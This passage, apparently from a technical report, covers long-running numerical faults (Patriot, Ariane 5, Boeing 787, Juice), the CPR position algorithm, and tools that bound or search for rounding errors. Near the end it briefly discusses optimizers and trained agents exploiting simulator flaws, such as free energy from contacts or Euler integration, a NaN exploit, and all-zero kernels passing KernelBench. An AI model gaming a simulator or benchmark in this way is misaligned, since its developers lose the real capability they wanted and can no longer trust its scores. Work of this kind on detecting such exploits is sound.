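For pulses one second apart, the result is wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud missile moves about 2 mm.

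The two errors stopped cancelling after programmers improved the software. Patriot's original targets were aircraft and cruise missiles at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and the Army had to adapt it to ballistic missiles more than twice as fast. According to Skeel, one of the changes added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The program could then subtract a time from the old routine from a time that was almost exact:

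t₂ − t₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + 2⁻²⁰t₁

The extra term is the total clock error since start-up. Keeping the old routine everywhere or replacing it everywhere would have been safe.

Skeel does not say who told him about the change, but his explanation accounts for the tracking error, which GAO's alone does not. It also fits the schedule reported in *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), which cites congressional evidence that the Army and the manufacturer assessed and incorporated the change for intercepting Scuds in less than a week in 1990.

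### 575 metres or 687

The published distances differ because they assume different missile speeds. An appendix to GAO's findings lists a shift of 687 metres after 100 hours. Dividing that by 0.3433 seconds gives a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, and the appendix's other rows give similar speeds. But GAO's main text puts a Scud's speed at 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Skeel's "more than half a kilometer" fits either speed. Nobody knows which distance is closer for the missile that hit Dhahran, because the battery did not record its data. American commanders had decided against using external recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

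The choice of speed doesn't affect whether the battery could track the missile. Israeli crews, who did use recorders, had measured a shift of 20% of the range gate after 8 hours. Since the shift is proportional to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours, enough for the system to lose a Scud, and 250% after 100 hours.

### A warning without a number

The designers expected a Patriot battery to avoid detection by moving often and running for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf War, the Army placed batteries in fixed positions to guard airfields and cities. The battery at Dhahran had run for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February 1991.

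The office responsible for the software had received the Israeli measurements on 11 February. Its officials assumed that other users ran their systems for less than 8 hours at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February that very long run times could shift the range gate. They did not define "very long" and had not used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit. Restarting the battery every few hours would have prevented large shifts, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

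The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. It had been in Riyadh since 24 February, according to Saǧlam, but did not have the highest delivery priority.

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, notes that GAO does not say whether the requirements set a limit on running time. He also discusses why the calculation used the time since start-up, a question raised by the software engineer Martyn Thomas. The time since the start of the current radar scan would have stayed small, so even an imprecise value of 0.1 would have done no harm. More accurate timing might still not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

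### Ariane 5 and a number above 32,767

The first Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up within 40 seconds of the command to ignite its main engine. It carried two units that measured its orientation and velocity, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Investigators found both in the wreckage and read out their memories. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the findings of the official inquiry board, gives the following sequence:

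1. At 36.7 seconds, the standby unit tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a signed 16-bit integer. The largest such integer is 32,767, and the number was larger. The program, written in the language Ada, raised an error.
2. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error, and it did so.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. It sent a diagnostic bit pattern to the main computer, which had no working unit left to switch to.
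4. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, correcting a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The air pressure tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The horizontal bias, BH, was the number that did not fit. It is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and the program used it to judge how well the unit had aligned itself with gravity and north. Alignment makes sense only while the rocket stands still, but on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew could resume the countdown quickly after a late hold, without a normal realignment of 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the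 two rockets could share software.

### Why the value had been safe on Ariane 4

The engineers examined every operation that could raise an error and found seven variables at risk of overflow when converted to integers. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%. They chose these three because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

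This was correct for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept BH well within the limit for the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at first and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so BH passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

The timing allows a rough estimate of the margin on Ariane 4. If BH grew in proportion to time on both rockets, but five times as fast on Ariane 5, it would have grown as much in 30 seconds on Ariane 5 as in 150 seconds on Ariane 4. Ariane 4 ran the procedure for only 40 seconds, so BH would have reached about 27% of its limit. If BH grew with the square of the time, it would have reached about 36%. Either way, the margin would have looked comfortable to an engineer thinking of Ariane 4.

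The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. The source code also did not directly record why BH was unprotected. A tool that proves bounds on a program's variables would also have needed Ariane 5's trajectory, because with Ariane 4's it would have confirmed that BH was safe.

The full flight simulations could have caught the fault, but they used software models in place of the two units. Engineers had planned to connect the real ones but decided against it in 1992, partly because the test signals would be too imprecise to check navigation accuracy. Lions and the board accept the technical arguments but think a less accurate test with the real units would have been better. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight.

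### An error caught and badly handled

The overflow itself was harmless, because nothing used the result of the alignment after lift-off. If the conversion had returned 32,767 without raising an error, the rocket would probably have kept flying. Ada reported the error, as a careful programmer would want, but the rocket was lost because the unit was designed to shut down after any error. That rule made sense for a random hardware fault, when the other unit would still be working, but both units ran the same program on the same input, so they failed together. Even programs written by separate teams could have shared this fault if both teams had received Ariane 4's speeds as the requirement.

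A rocket cannot restart its navigation unit in flight, because the unit cannot easily recalculate the rocket's orientation. The board therefore recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimate. It also asked for a review of all flight software to find unstated assumptions and verify the range of every internal variable.

### The Boeing 787 after 248 days

Boeing found the fault in the 787 during laboratory testing, before it caused an accident. Each of the aircraft's four main generators has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then goes into a safe mode and stops supplying electricity. If a crew switched on all four units at the same time, they would all stop together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, even in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, warned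 that this could cause loss of control and issued a directive, which the Federal Register (2015) published on 1 May.

The FAA does not give the counter's size or unit, but a signed 32-bit integer that counts hundredths of a second fits well:

2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.55 days

The directive required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, starting within a week for aircraft already overdue. It affected 28 aircraft registered in the United States, and each power-down took an hour of work and cost an estimated $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this requirement with a permanent repair and gave airlines 12 months to install new generator software.

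The 787 has had other limits on its running time. AVweb's *Dreamliner Reset AD Issued* (2016) reports that all three flight control modules could reset at the same time after more than 21 days of continuous power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) warned that after 51 days the aircraft could lose the function that rejects out-of-date data. If a network switch also failed, both pilots could see a wrong airspeed or altitude with no sign of a fault. An undetected wrong reading is more dangerous than a plain failure, just as a plausible wrong number is worse than a NaN.

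The FAA does not name a cause for these limits, and there is little evidence that overflow explains them too. An unsigned 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, which is close to 51 days but not equal to it.

### A spacecraft that fell silent in 2025

The clearest recent case is Juice, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. On 16 July 2025, a ground station in Spain could not contact it, and neither could a second station. Juice was about 200 million km away, so engineers had to send each command blind and wait 22 minutes to learn whether it had worked. Six attempts to turn the antenna towards Earth failed. After almost 20 hours, a command switched on the amplifier for the spacecraft's transmitter and restored contact.

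According to ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* (2025), the function that switches the amplifier on and off uses a timer that restarts from zero every 16 months. If the timer restarts while the function is using it, the amplifier stays off. The spacecraft would have reset itself two weeks later, but waiting would have delayed preparations for its flyby of Venus on 31 August.

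ESA does not give the timer's size. An unsigned 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second restarts after 497 days, or a little over 16 months, so Juice may have had the same kind of counter as the 787 with one more usable bit. The restart itself was normal, and the failure also required a coincidence.

A recall of hospital ventilators shows that running-time limits also occur outside aerospace, though the cause may not be arithmetic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in *Hamilton Medical Inc. Recalls HAMILTON-C1, C2, C3, T1 Ventilators for Software Issues* that four models could stop, with an alarm, after more than 91 days of use on newborns without a restart. The manufacturer had received 80 complaints but no reports of injuries or deaths. The recall covered 21,429 machines, according to FDAnews' *FDA Deems Hamilton Ventilator Recall Class I for Software Issue Causing Device*.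 Putting a machine on standby did not clear the fault, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall HAMILTON C1 Ventilator* (2023), so a ventilator that a hospital thought it had rested could still be nearing the limit. The same entry lists the cause only as software design, and 91 days does not match the overflow time of any obvious counter.

### What each check had assumed

| System | Assumed range or running time | Actual or possible use | How the fault came to light |
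|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | A few hours at one site | Over 100 hours | Israeli recordings, two weeks before the attack |
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal velocity of Ariane 4 | Velocity built up five times as fast | Loss of the rocket |
| Boeing 787 | Presumably a power-down within 248 days | No limit before 2015 | Laboratory test |
| Juice | Presumably no use of the timer as it restarts | Use at that moment | Loss of contact |

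The word "presumably" is necessary because neither the FAA nor ESA describes what the programmers had assumed. Investigators found the original reasoning only for Ariane, and it was sound for the rocket the engineers had in mind. The Patriot's designers also had good reason to expect short runs, because the battery was supposed to keep moving. In both cases the code stayed in service after conditions changed, and nobody rechecked the assumptions.

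Tests of ordinary length would not have revealed most of these faults. A Patriot battery would have shown a shift of about 7 metres after one hour, and a 787 generator would have worked normally for eight months. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot to look for other problems that appear only during long operation.

### Chance use and deliberate search

Ordinary use triggered the faults in Patriot, Ariane 5 and Juice. An optimization search could trigger some of them much sooner if it controls the quantity that leads to the fault and its score improves as it gets closer to the fault.

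If a planner had chosen Ariane's trajectory by scoring candidates on how quickly they gained horizontal speed, each improvement would also have raised BH. The search would have moved steadily towards the overflow even though BH was not part of the score, and a safety margin based on typical trajectories would have given little protection. If the simulator had used software models in place of the real units, as the actual flight simulations did, the failure might never have appeared during planning. Unlike Feldt's simulator, this one could model the physics correctly, and the flight software would still fail on the highest-scoring trajectory.

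A simulated attacker could find the Patriot fault by gradual search. According to GAO, the shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the battery's running time, so an attacker that tried different missiles and launch times would find the tracking slightly worse with every hour of delay. It could keep delaying the launch until the battery lost the target. GAO reports no sign that Iraq knew of the weakness when its missile arrived on the battery's fifth day of running.

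Juice's fault shows no such trend, because the amplifier works normally until the function and the timer's restart coincide. A search that only checks whether the amplifier works would do little better than random trials. An agent also cannot make the 787's counter overflow unless it can keep the power on for 248 days. Most training episodes are far too short to reach such a limit, but the program that manages them may run for weeks, and starting a new episode does not necessarily reset all of its counters.

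## The aircraft position code and the tools that bound rounding error

Field recordings revealed the Patriot's timing error, and a laboratory test revealed the Boeing 787's counter overflow. Researchers can also prove, before a program runs, how far its arithmetic can differ from the real-number model. Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, so it still holds when an optimizer picks the inputs. Researchers at NASA and partner institutes proved such a bound for a short program that encodes aircraft positions. Others have built tools that bound rounding errors automatically, but these tools can't yet handle a typical physics simulator.

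### A position in 35 bits

Most commercial aircraft broadcast their position and velocity to nearby aircraft and ground stations through a system called ADS-B. A position message has 35 bits for latitude and longitude. One of them marks the message format, which leaves 17 for each coordinate. Dividing 360 degrees into 2¹⁷ equal steps would make each step about 300 metres long, too coarse for safe navigation.

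Compact Position Reporting (CPR) reduces the steps to about 5 metres by leaving out the part of the position that rarely changes. In the basic format, it divides latitude into zones of 6 degrees, or 360 nautical miles, and each zone into 2¹⁷ bins. The aircraft sends only its bin number, and the receiver has to work out the zone. For latitude L and zone size D, the bin number is

Y = ⌊2¹⁷ × mod(L, D)/D + ½⌋, with mod(L, D) = L − D⌊L/D⌋

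The brackets ⌊ ⌋ stand for the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, and mod(L, D) is the distance from the bottom of the zone. If Y is 2¹⁷, the message contains 0, because the position belongs to the lowest bin of the next zone.

A receiver that already has a rough position R for the aircraft calculates the zone as

j = ⌊R/D⌋ + ⌊½ + mod(R, D)/D − Y/2¹⁷⌋

and the latitude as D(j + Y/2¹⁷). A receiver with no rough position needs two messages, one based on 60 zones around the globe and one based on 59. The two grids drift apart by about 0.1 degrees per zone, so the two bin numbers together identify the zone.

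Longitude works the same way, except that the number of zones falls from 59 at the equator to 1 near the poles, which keeps the zones about equally wide. The sender and the receiver must therefore use the same number of zones.

### A requirement that fails in exact arithmetic

Pilots and manufacturers had reported wrong positions from CPR. In *A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, Dutle, Moscato and colleagues looked for the cause with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They began by assuming exact arithmetic. Even then, they could not prove the published standard's claim that decoding works whenever the rough position is within half a zone of the aircraft, because the claim is false.

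In one counterexample, the aircraft is at 5.99999997765 degrees and the rough position is 2.99999998882 degrees, just under 3 degrees away. The aircraft is so close to the top of its zone that the message contains 0. In the formula for j, the first floor is 0 and the second is ⌊0.99999999814⌋, which is also 0. The receiver puts the aircraft at latitude 0, an error of 360 nautical miles.

In float32, the same example happens to give the correct result. The two latitudes round to 6 and 3, the second floor becomes 1, and the receiver gets 6 degrees. A low-precision test would therefore have missed this fault in the mathematics.

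Dutle and colleagues reduced the permitted distance by only half a bin, about 2.5 metres, and proved that decoding then always works in exact arithmetic. They fixed a similar fault in the two-message method by reducing its limit by one bin.

### Rounding before a floor

The floor function can turn a tiny error into a large one. If a value should be 1 but the program computes 0.999999, the error is a millionth before taking the floor and 1 after. In CPR, an error of 1 in the bin number shifts the computed position by about 5 metres, while the same error in the zone number shifts it by 360 nautical miles.

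Between 64 and 90 degrees, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻¹⁷ degrees apart, so a bin in the 60-zone format is only six numbers wide, which leaves little room for rounding error. Dutle and colleagues ran the standard's formulas in float32 on the standard's own test positions, and 162 of 232 latitude encodings were wrong. Decoding with a rough position failed for 46 of 116 positions, and decoding with two messages failed for 28 of 116.

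Float64 was much more accurate but still produced some errors. GPS equipment commonly stores a latitude as a 32-bit integer, and the researchers tested all 2³² values. The standard's formula was off by one bin for 27,259 of them.

The largest error that Dutle, Moscato and colleagues report is in a later paper, *Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*. For an aircraft at latitude −77.368 and longitude 180, a float32 program recovers a position about 1,500 nautical miles away. The number of longitude zones changes from 13 to 12 at a latitude of about −77.3679, only 0.0001 degrees away, so the sender and receiver probably used different numbers of zones. The paper traces some of the algorithm's early problems to the same mismatch.

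### A version with nothing to round

Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, rewrote the formulas so that no rounding error reaches a floor. Their program receives the latitude as an integer n, which stands for 360n/2³² degrees. Since a zone is 360/60 degrees, L/D is simply 60n/2³². For northern latitudes, the bin number becomes

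Y = ⌊(60n + 2¹⁴) × 2⁻¹⁵⌋ − 2¹⁷⌊(60n + 2¹⁴) × 2⁻³²⌋

The number in brackets is a whole number below 2³⁸, which float64 stores exactly, and multiplying it by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the inputs to both floors are exact. In decoding, the zone number is also exact. The zone size, 360/60 or 360/59, can still introduce a rounding error, but the researchers proved that the resulting position stays within half a bin of the exact one.

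The later paper adds a version that uses only 32-bit unsigned integers, where the danger is wrap-around instead of rounding. While trying to prove it correct, Dutle and colleagues found that one subtraction could go below zero and wrap to a huge number. They fixed it by adding a multiple of the number of zones before subtracting, which a later remainder operation removes. They checked the table of longitude zones by computer for all of the roughly 62 million latitudes a receiver could decode. According to NASA's *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, the floating-point and integer versions are now the reference programs in the international standard.

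### Bounding the error of t/(t + 1)

CPR's encoder avoids rounding altogether, but most programs cannot. Static analysis can bound their rounding error without running them. *Rigorous Estimation of Floating-Point Round-off Errors with Symbolic Taylor Expansions* (Solovyev, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with t/(t + 1), where t is any float64 number from 0 to 999.

Interval arithmetic gives a loose bound because it treats t and d = t + 1 as unrelated. The sum d lies between 1 and 1000, so its rounding error is at most 512u, where u is the unit round-off, 2⁻⁵³. An error of δ in d changes t/d by about δt/d². Interval arithmetic combines the largest t, 999, with the smallest d, 1, although d is 1 only when t is 0. The resulting bound is 999 × 512u, or about 512,000u.

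Solovyev and colleagues' tool, FPTaylor, keeps t as a symbol. It gives each operation its own small unknown relative error, e₁ for the addition and e₂ for the division. The computed result is then

t(1 + e₂) / ((t + 1)(1 + e₁)), with |e₁| ≤ u and |e₂| ≤ u

A Taylor expansion approximates this for small e₁ and e₂:

t/(t + 1) − e₁ × t/(t + 1) + e₂ × t/(t + 1) + terms of order u²

The first term is the exact answer, so the error is at most 2u × t/(t + 1) plus a tiny remainder, which FPTaylor bounds separately. Interval arithmetic would still let t/(t + 1) reach 999, which gives a bound of 1,998u. FPTaylor instead searches for the maximum of t/(t + 1) with an optimizer that guarantees an upper bound. The maximum is below 1, so the error is at most 2u, or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is 256,000 times smaller than the first bound.

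The optimizer searches a smooth formula for the error, which is much easier than searching the jagged output of the floating-point run. But the bound is proved only for t from 0 to 999, so it no longer applies if a search can push t outside that range. At t = −1 the program divides by zero, and close to −1 the error can be enormous.

### What the tools prove

The tools differ in the question they answer and in whether they produce a proof that another program can check.

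| Tool | What it does | Separate proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gappa | Bounds values and errors in short calculations, mainly with intervals | Yes, for a proof assistant |
| Fluctuat | Bounds the error of a C program and shows where it arises | No |
| Astrée | Finds possible overflows, divisions by zero and similar faults in C programs | No |
| FPTaylor | Bounds the error of a formula, including functions such as sine | Optional, for HOL Light |
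| Daisy | Bounds the error of a program written over real numbers and helps choose a precision | Optional, for Coq or HOL4 |
| PRECiSA | Derives a symbolic error bound for a program | Yes, for PVS |
| Satire | Bounds the error of very large formulas | No |

Astrée checks for a different problem from the other tools. It can prove that nothing in a program overflows, but a program that passes can still lose all its correct digits. Titolo and colleagues note that engineers have used Astrée to check the main flight control software of commercial airliners. Engineers also combined it with Fluctuat to check the safety unit of a European cargo spacecraft.

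A separate proof is useful because the tools have bugs too. FPTaylor's proof output exposed a bug in the tool's first version. *Automatic Estimation of Verified Floating-Point Round-Off Errors via Static Analysis*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, introduced PRECiSA, which always supplies a certificate for its bounds.

FPTaylor took 1.2 seconds to bound the rounding error of t/(t + 1) at 1.66 × 10⁻¹⁶. Gappa and Fluctuat each took a hundredth of a second but gave looser bounds of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Both came very close to FPTaylor's bound once a user told them how to divide the range, but Fluctuat then took 28.5 seconds. In a wider comparison, *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (2015) found that FPTaylor gave the tightest bounds on 24 of 30 test programs.

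Some newer work bounds rounding error differently. *Numerical Fuzz* (2024) builds error bounds into a programming language's type system, so that checking the types also checks the bounds. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* replaces the worst-case bound with a threshold that the error exceeds only with a small, chosen probability. This avoids huge bounds caused by a few rare inputs, but an optimizer may be searching for those inputs.

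### Branches where the two runs part ways

A tight error bound can be misleading if a program contains a branch. Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan (2025), in *Satire*, give this float32 example, with x₁ and x₂ between 0.1 and 5:

y = 0.1x₁ if x₁² + x₂² ≤ 10, and y = 0.2x₂ otherwise

If the program takes the correct branch, the error in y is at most 5.96 × 10⁻⁸. But the sum of squares also has a rounding error, so the program may take the wrong branch when the exact sum is very close to 10. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ ≈ 3.16, one branch gives 0.01 and the other about 0.63. The error can therefore be about 0.62, ten million times the bound for a single branch.

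To find such cases, Satire loosens each condition by the largest possible rounding error. For a test a < b, it finds the region where the computed a could be less than the computed b, and the region where it might not be. The two regions overlap in a narrow band where the program could take either branch. In the example, this band is 5.96 × 10⁻⁶ wide in float32 and 10⁻¹⁴ wide in float64. Higher precision narrows the band but leaves the jump almost unchanged.

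Satire also reports an upper limit for the jump, which can be much too high. For this example it gives 0.99. That is the largest difference between the branches anywhere in the input range, although x₂ cannot be 5 when the sum is near 10. For a ray-tracing program, its limit was 87.7, while the largest jump in ten million random tests was 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. The true maximum could be anywhere between the two, since random inputs seldom land in such a thin band.

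A program can instead detect the problem as it runs. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) describes tools that rewrite a program's tests to do this. If E is the largest possible error in the sum, the rewritten example would use the first branch only when the computed sum is at most 10 − E, and the second only when it is more than 10 + E. In between, it would issue a warning. Researchers have generated code with such checks for part of DAIDALUS, NASA software that helps drones keep a safe distance from other aircraft.

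### Loops, contacts and library functions

Most static tools handle only formulas without loops, so a user has to unroll each loop by writing out every repetition as one long formula. FPTaylor can handle about 200 operations. Tirpankar and colleagues report that Satire bounded the error of a 128 × 128 matrix multiplication, with about 4.2 million operations, in 14 minutes. Satire avoids FPTaylor's slowdown by adding up the effect of each rounding error in one backward pass through the formula, instead of tracing every path separately.

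For the largest formulas, Satire replaces parts of the calculation with new variables that have a known range and error. This saves time but discards the relationships between quantities, so the bounds can become too wide, as they do for x − x in interval arithmetic.

These sizes are still small for a simulation. Satire's models of heat flow covered 32 time steps and took from 24 minutes to more than three hours to analyze. One episode of the HalfCheetah task has 5,000 physics steps, and each step also involves contacts with the ground.

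Contacts are difficult because each one adds a branch, depending on whether the bodies touch. Ten possible contacts allow 1,024 combinations in one step and more than a million in two. Satire's test programs include ray tracing and small geometric calculations, but no solver for several bodies in contact. Cheney's soft robots gained their free energy through contact, so this gap matters to anyone who wants to rule out exploits.

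Rounding error is hard to bound usefully in iterative methods, which improve an answer step by step, even when the number of steps is fixed. Tirpankar and colleagues analysed 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method on a system of 27 equations. From the third iteration to the thirteenth, the float32 error bound for the step size was 3.6 to 9.7 times the smallest size the step could have. Using float64 for 17% of the operations reduced this only to 3.3 to 8.6 times. They present this reduction as a benefit of mixed precision, but neither bound guarantees that the step has the right sign. The real errors may be far smaller than these bounds.

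Functions such as sine and exponential add another assumption, because IEEE 754 does not require libraries to round them correctly. FPTaylor can allow a larger error for each call, but the user has to know how accurate the library is.

Satire also gains speed by ignoring subnormal numbers, infinity and NaN, so its analysis would miss both Feldt's NaN exploit and Foerster's use of flush to zero. It drops terms of order u² too, on the grounds that they are about as small as subnormal numbers. This is incorrect for float32, where u² is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ and subnormals are below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The u² terms are usually negligible, but they can become large when a denominator is close to zero. FPTaylor bounds them and warns the user when they are large.

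### A verified simulation of a spring

A human can sometimes prove what an automatic tool cannot. Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved an error bound for a complete, though very simple, simulation in C. It models a block on a spring with position q and momentum p, starting from q = 1 and p = 0. The program uses float32 and the leapfrog method, which calculates the next values as

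q′ = q + hp − (h²/2)q and p′ = p − (h/2)(q + q′)

The program takes 1,000 time steps of h = 1/32, enough for about five swings. Euler's method, which gave Sims's creatures their free energy, would multiply the spring's energy by about 2.65 over the same run.

Kellison and Appel separated the error of the method from the error of the arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, one leapfrog step differs from the true motion by at most h³, about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. Rounding adds at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Each step can also enlarge earlier errors, but by a factor of no more than 1.000004. Adding everything up gives these limits after 1,000 steps:

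| Source of error | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Time step | 0.0306 |
| Rounding | 0.00014 |
| Total | 0.0308 |

Rounding therefore accounts for less than half a percent of the total bound. A shorter time step would improve the simulation's accuracy much more than switching to float64 would.

The proof had to avoid a circular argument, because the rounding error of a step depends on the size of p and q, which depends on the rounding errors of all earlier steps. Kellison and Appel assumed that neither value ever exceeds 1.0041 in size, calculated the rounding error on that basis, and then proved step by step that the accumulated errors never push either value past that limit.

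The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument, including the link to the C code. That link was fairly easy to prove, taking 47 lines of proof for 21 lines of C. The mathematics took more work, and Kellison and Appel expect another equation or method to require substantial effort again. Their spring has a known exact solution and never hits anything, so the proof avoids the branches that make contact simulations difficult.

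Researchers have verified a few other numerical programs in similar ways. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011) bounds both the rounding error and the numerical method's own error in a C program that simulates waves in one dimension. *A Unified Coq Framework for Verifying C Programs with Floating-Point Computations* gives a certified error bound for a program that processes radar images.

Another approach is to certify a single solution instead of the program that computes it. In *Verified Numerics to Solve Differential Equations*, Mehta (2026) approximates the solution of f′ = f(1 − f) with f(0) = 0.5 by a polynomial with 12 non-zero coefficients. The polynomial is guaranteed to stay within 0.0143 of the true solution for every t between −2.5 and 2.5. The exact solution is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and near t = 2.5 the polynomial is off by only about 0.002. The guarantee applies to the coefficients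 themselves, so it would hold even if the program that found them had made large rounding errors.

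## Finding bad inputs by search and by re-running the calculation

Proofs like Kellison and Appel's do not yet cover simulators with contacts. For these programs, an optimizer can search for inputs that maximize the rounding error. Any input it finds shows that the worst error is at least that large, while a static bound gives an upper limit. A second approach repeats a single calculation with slightly different rounding to see whether the result changes. Both approaches can miss errors, and some numerical problems pass the obvious checks.

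### Narrowing the input ranges

In 2014, Chiang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, in *Efficient Search for Inputs Causing High Floating-point Errors*, introduced a tool called S3FP. It runs a program twice on the same input, once at the normal precision and once at a higher one, and treats the difference as the error. The user supplies a range for each input, and the search repeats three steps:

1. Split the inputs at random into two groups. Take the upper half of every range in one group and the lower half in the other, then the reverse. Do this for several random splits, and add the two cases where all the ranges are upper halves or all are lower halves.
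2. Run the program on a few random inputs from each of these sets of ranges, and score the set by its largest error.
3. Continue from the set with the highest score, and occasionally return to the original ranges to avoid getting stuck.

Searching smaller input ranges works if bad inputs lie close together. In a combustion program with nine inputs, the largest relative error in a million random samples from the full ranges was 0.00086. A million samples from one smaller set of ranges had errors as large as 0.0043, while a million from another had none above 0.0000004.

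Chiang and colleagues ran 48 experiments, most limited to one hour. S3FP's method found the highest error in 39, two other guided searches in 6, and plain random testing in 3. The largest error came from adding 2,048 numbers between −100 and 100 in float32. S3FP found a relative error of 44, while random testing reached 0.11 in the same time. Several programs ran on graphics processors, including a matrix multiplication where S3FP reached a relative error of 12 and random testing reached 0.0004.

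The method needs many runs. On a Fourier transform with half a million inputs, it completed only about 800 runs in an hour, and the relative errors it found were slightly lower than those found by random testing. A long physics simulation would present the same problem.

### Following the condition numbers

The high-precision run takes most of the time. According to Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Floating-Point Errors via Atomic Conditions*, 128-bit arithmetic is about 100 times slower than float64. Their tool, ATOMU, does not need it during the search. It uses condition numbers, which measure how much an operation magnifies a relative error in its input. For a function f of one variable, the condition number is

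Γ = |x f′(x) / f(x)|

For the subtraction x − y, an error in x grows by a factor of |x/(x − y)|, which is enormous when x and y are nearly equal. For multiplication and division the factor is 1. The error after each operation is then approximately

new error = old error × Γ + a rounding error of at most about 2 ulps

The last term is always small, so a large relative error in the result requires a large Γ at some step. A program can calculate Γ in ordinary float64.

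For the earlier expression (1 − cos x)/x² at x = 10⁻⁷, the computed cosine has a relative error of only 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but subtracting it from 1 has a condition number of 2 × 10¹⁴. Multiplying the two gives an estimated relative error of 0.0008 in the result, which matches the program's output of 0.4996 instead of 0.5.

ATOMU starts with 100,000 random inputs from the whole float64 range. For each operation that could have a large condition number, Γ, it then runs an evolutionary search of 10,000 steps. Each step picks an input, favouring those with a high Γ for that operation, and adds random noise to it. The noise shrinks from about a hundredth of the input to 10⁻¹³ of it, so the search can find bad inputs that lie in a very narrow range. ATOMU returns a list with one input for each operation whose Γ exceeded 10.

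Zou and colleagues tested ATOMU on 88 functions from the GNU Scientific Library, a widely used collection of mathematical routines. ATOMU found relative errors above 0.1% in 42 of them and took 0.34 seconds per function on average. Confirming the errors with a high-precision library took another 0.09 seconds. An earlier tool, DEMC, needed almost ten minutes per function. On the 49 functions that both tools analysed, ATOMU found significant errors in 28 and DEMC in 20.

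These counts overstate the danger from optimizers, because many of the errors are large only relative to a tiny correct result. The largest relative error was 3 × 10²¹², where the library returned 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the right answer was about −4 × 10⁻²²⁹. An optimizer whose score included this function as a term would gain almost nothing from the error. The error matters if a later step magnifies it, as the division by x² does in the cosine example. A search for exploits should therefore maximize the absolute error in the final score.

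Large condition numbers also cause false alarms. *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* (2025) gives the example of log(1), which has an infinite condition number. The result is still exact because the input 1 has no rounding error to magnify. *OFP-Repair* (2025) makes the same point about subtracting two nearly equal numbers that are both exact.

### Newer search tools

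Evolutionary search is slow to find the point where a subtraction gives zero. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematically-Guided Detection of Floating-Point Errors*, solve for it directly. Their tool, MGDE, sets the result of the operation to zero and applies Newton's method from several starting points. Near a solution, Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step. If a program computes sin(x) − 0.4, for example, the condition number of the subtraction is largest where sin(x) = 0.4. One input the method leads to is 0.411516846067, where the float64 result has a relative error of 7 × 10⁻⁵.

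On 88 functions with a single input, MGDE found 89 faults in 44 functions. FPCC, an earlier tool that also follows condition numbers, found 48 faults in 29 functions and took 6.4 times as long. MGDE also found nine faults in programs with several inputs, averaging 0.64 seconds per program, while FPCC found none in 100 seconds per program. Tan and colleagues filter out false alarms by injecting small perturbations into the program and watching the result.

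Testing practice for graphics processors lags behind these methods. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) found that many developers still change inputs at random to trigger numerical faults, and it recommends automated methods that mutate inputs systematically. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) addresses how to decide whether an output is wrong. Its test calculates an exact value and an error bound for each element, instead of applying one fixed tolerance to all outputs, like the one that let kernels full of zeros pass KernelBench.

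### Failures in physics engines

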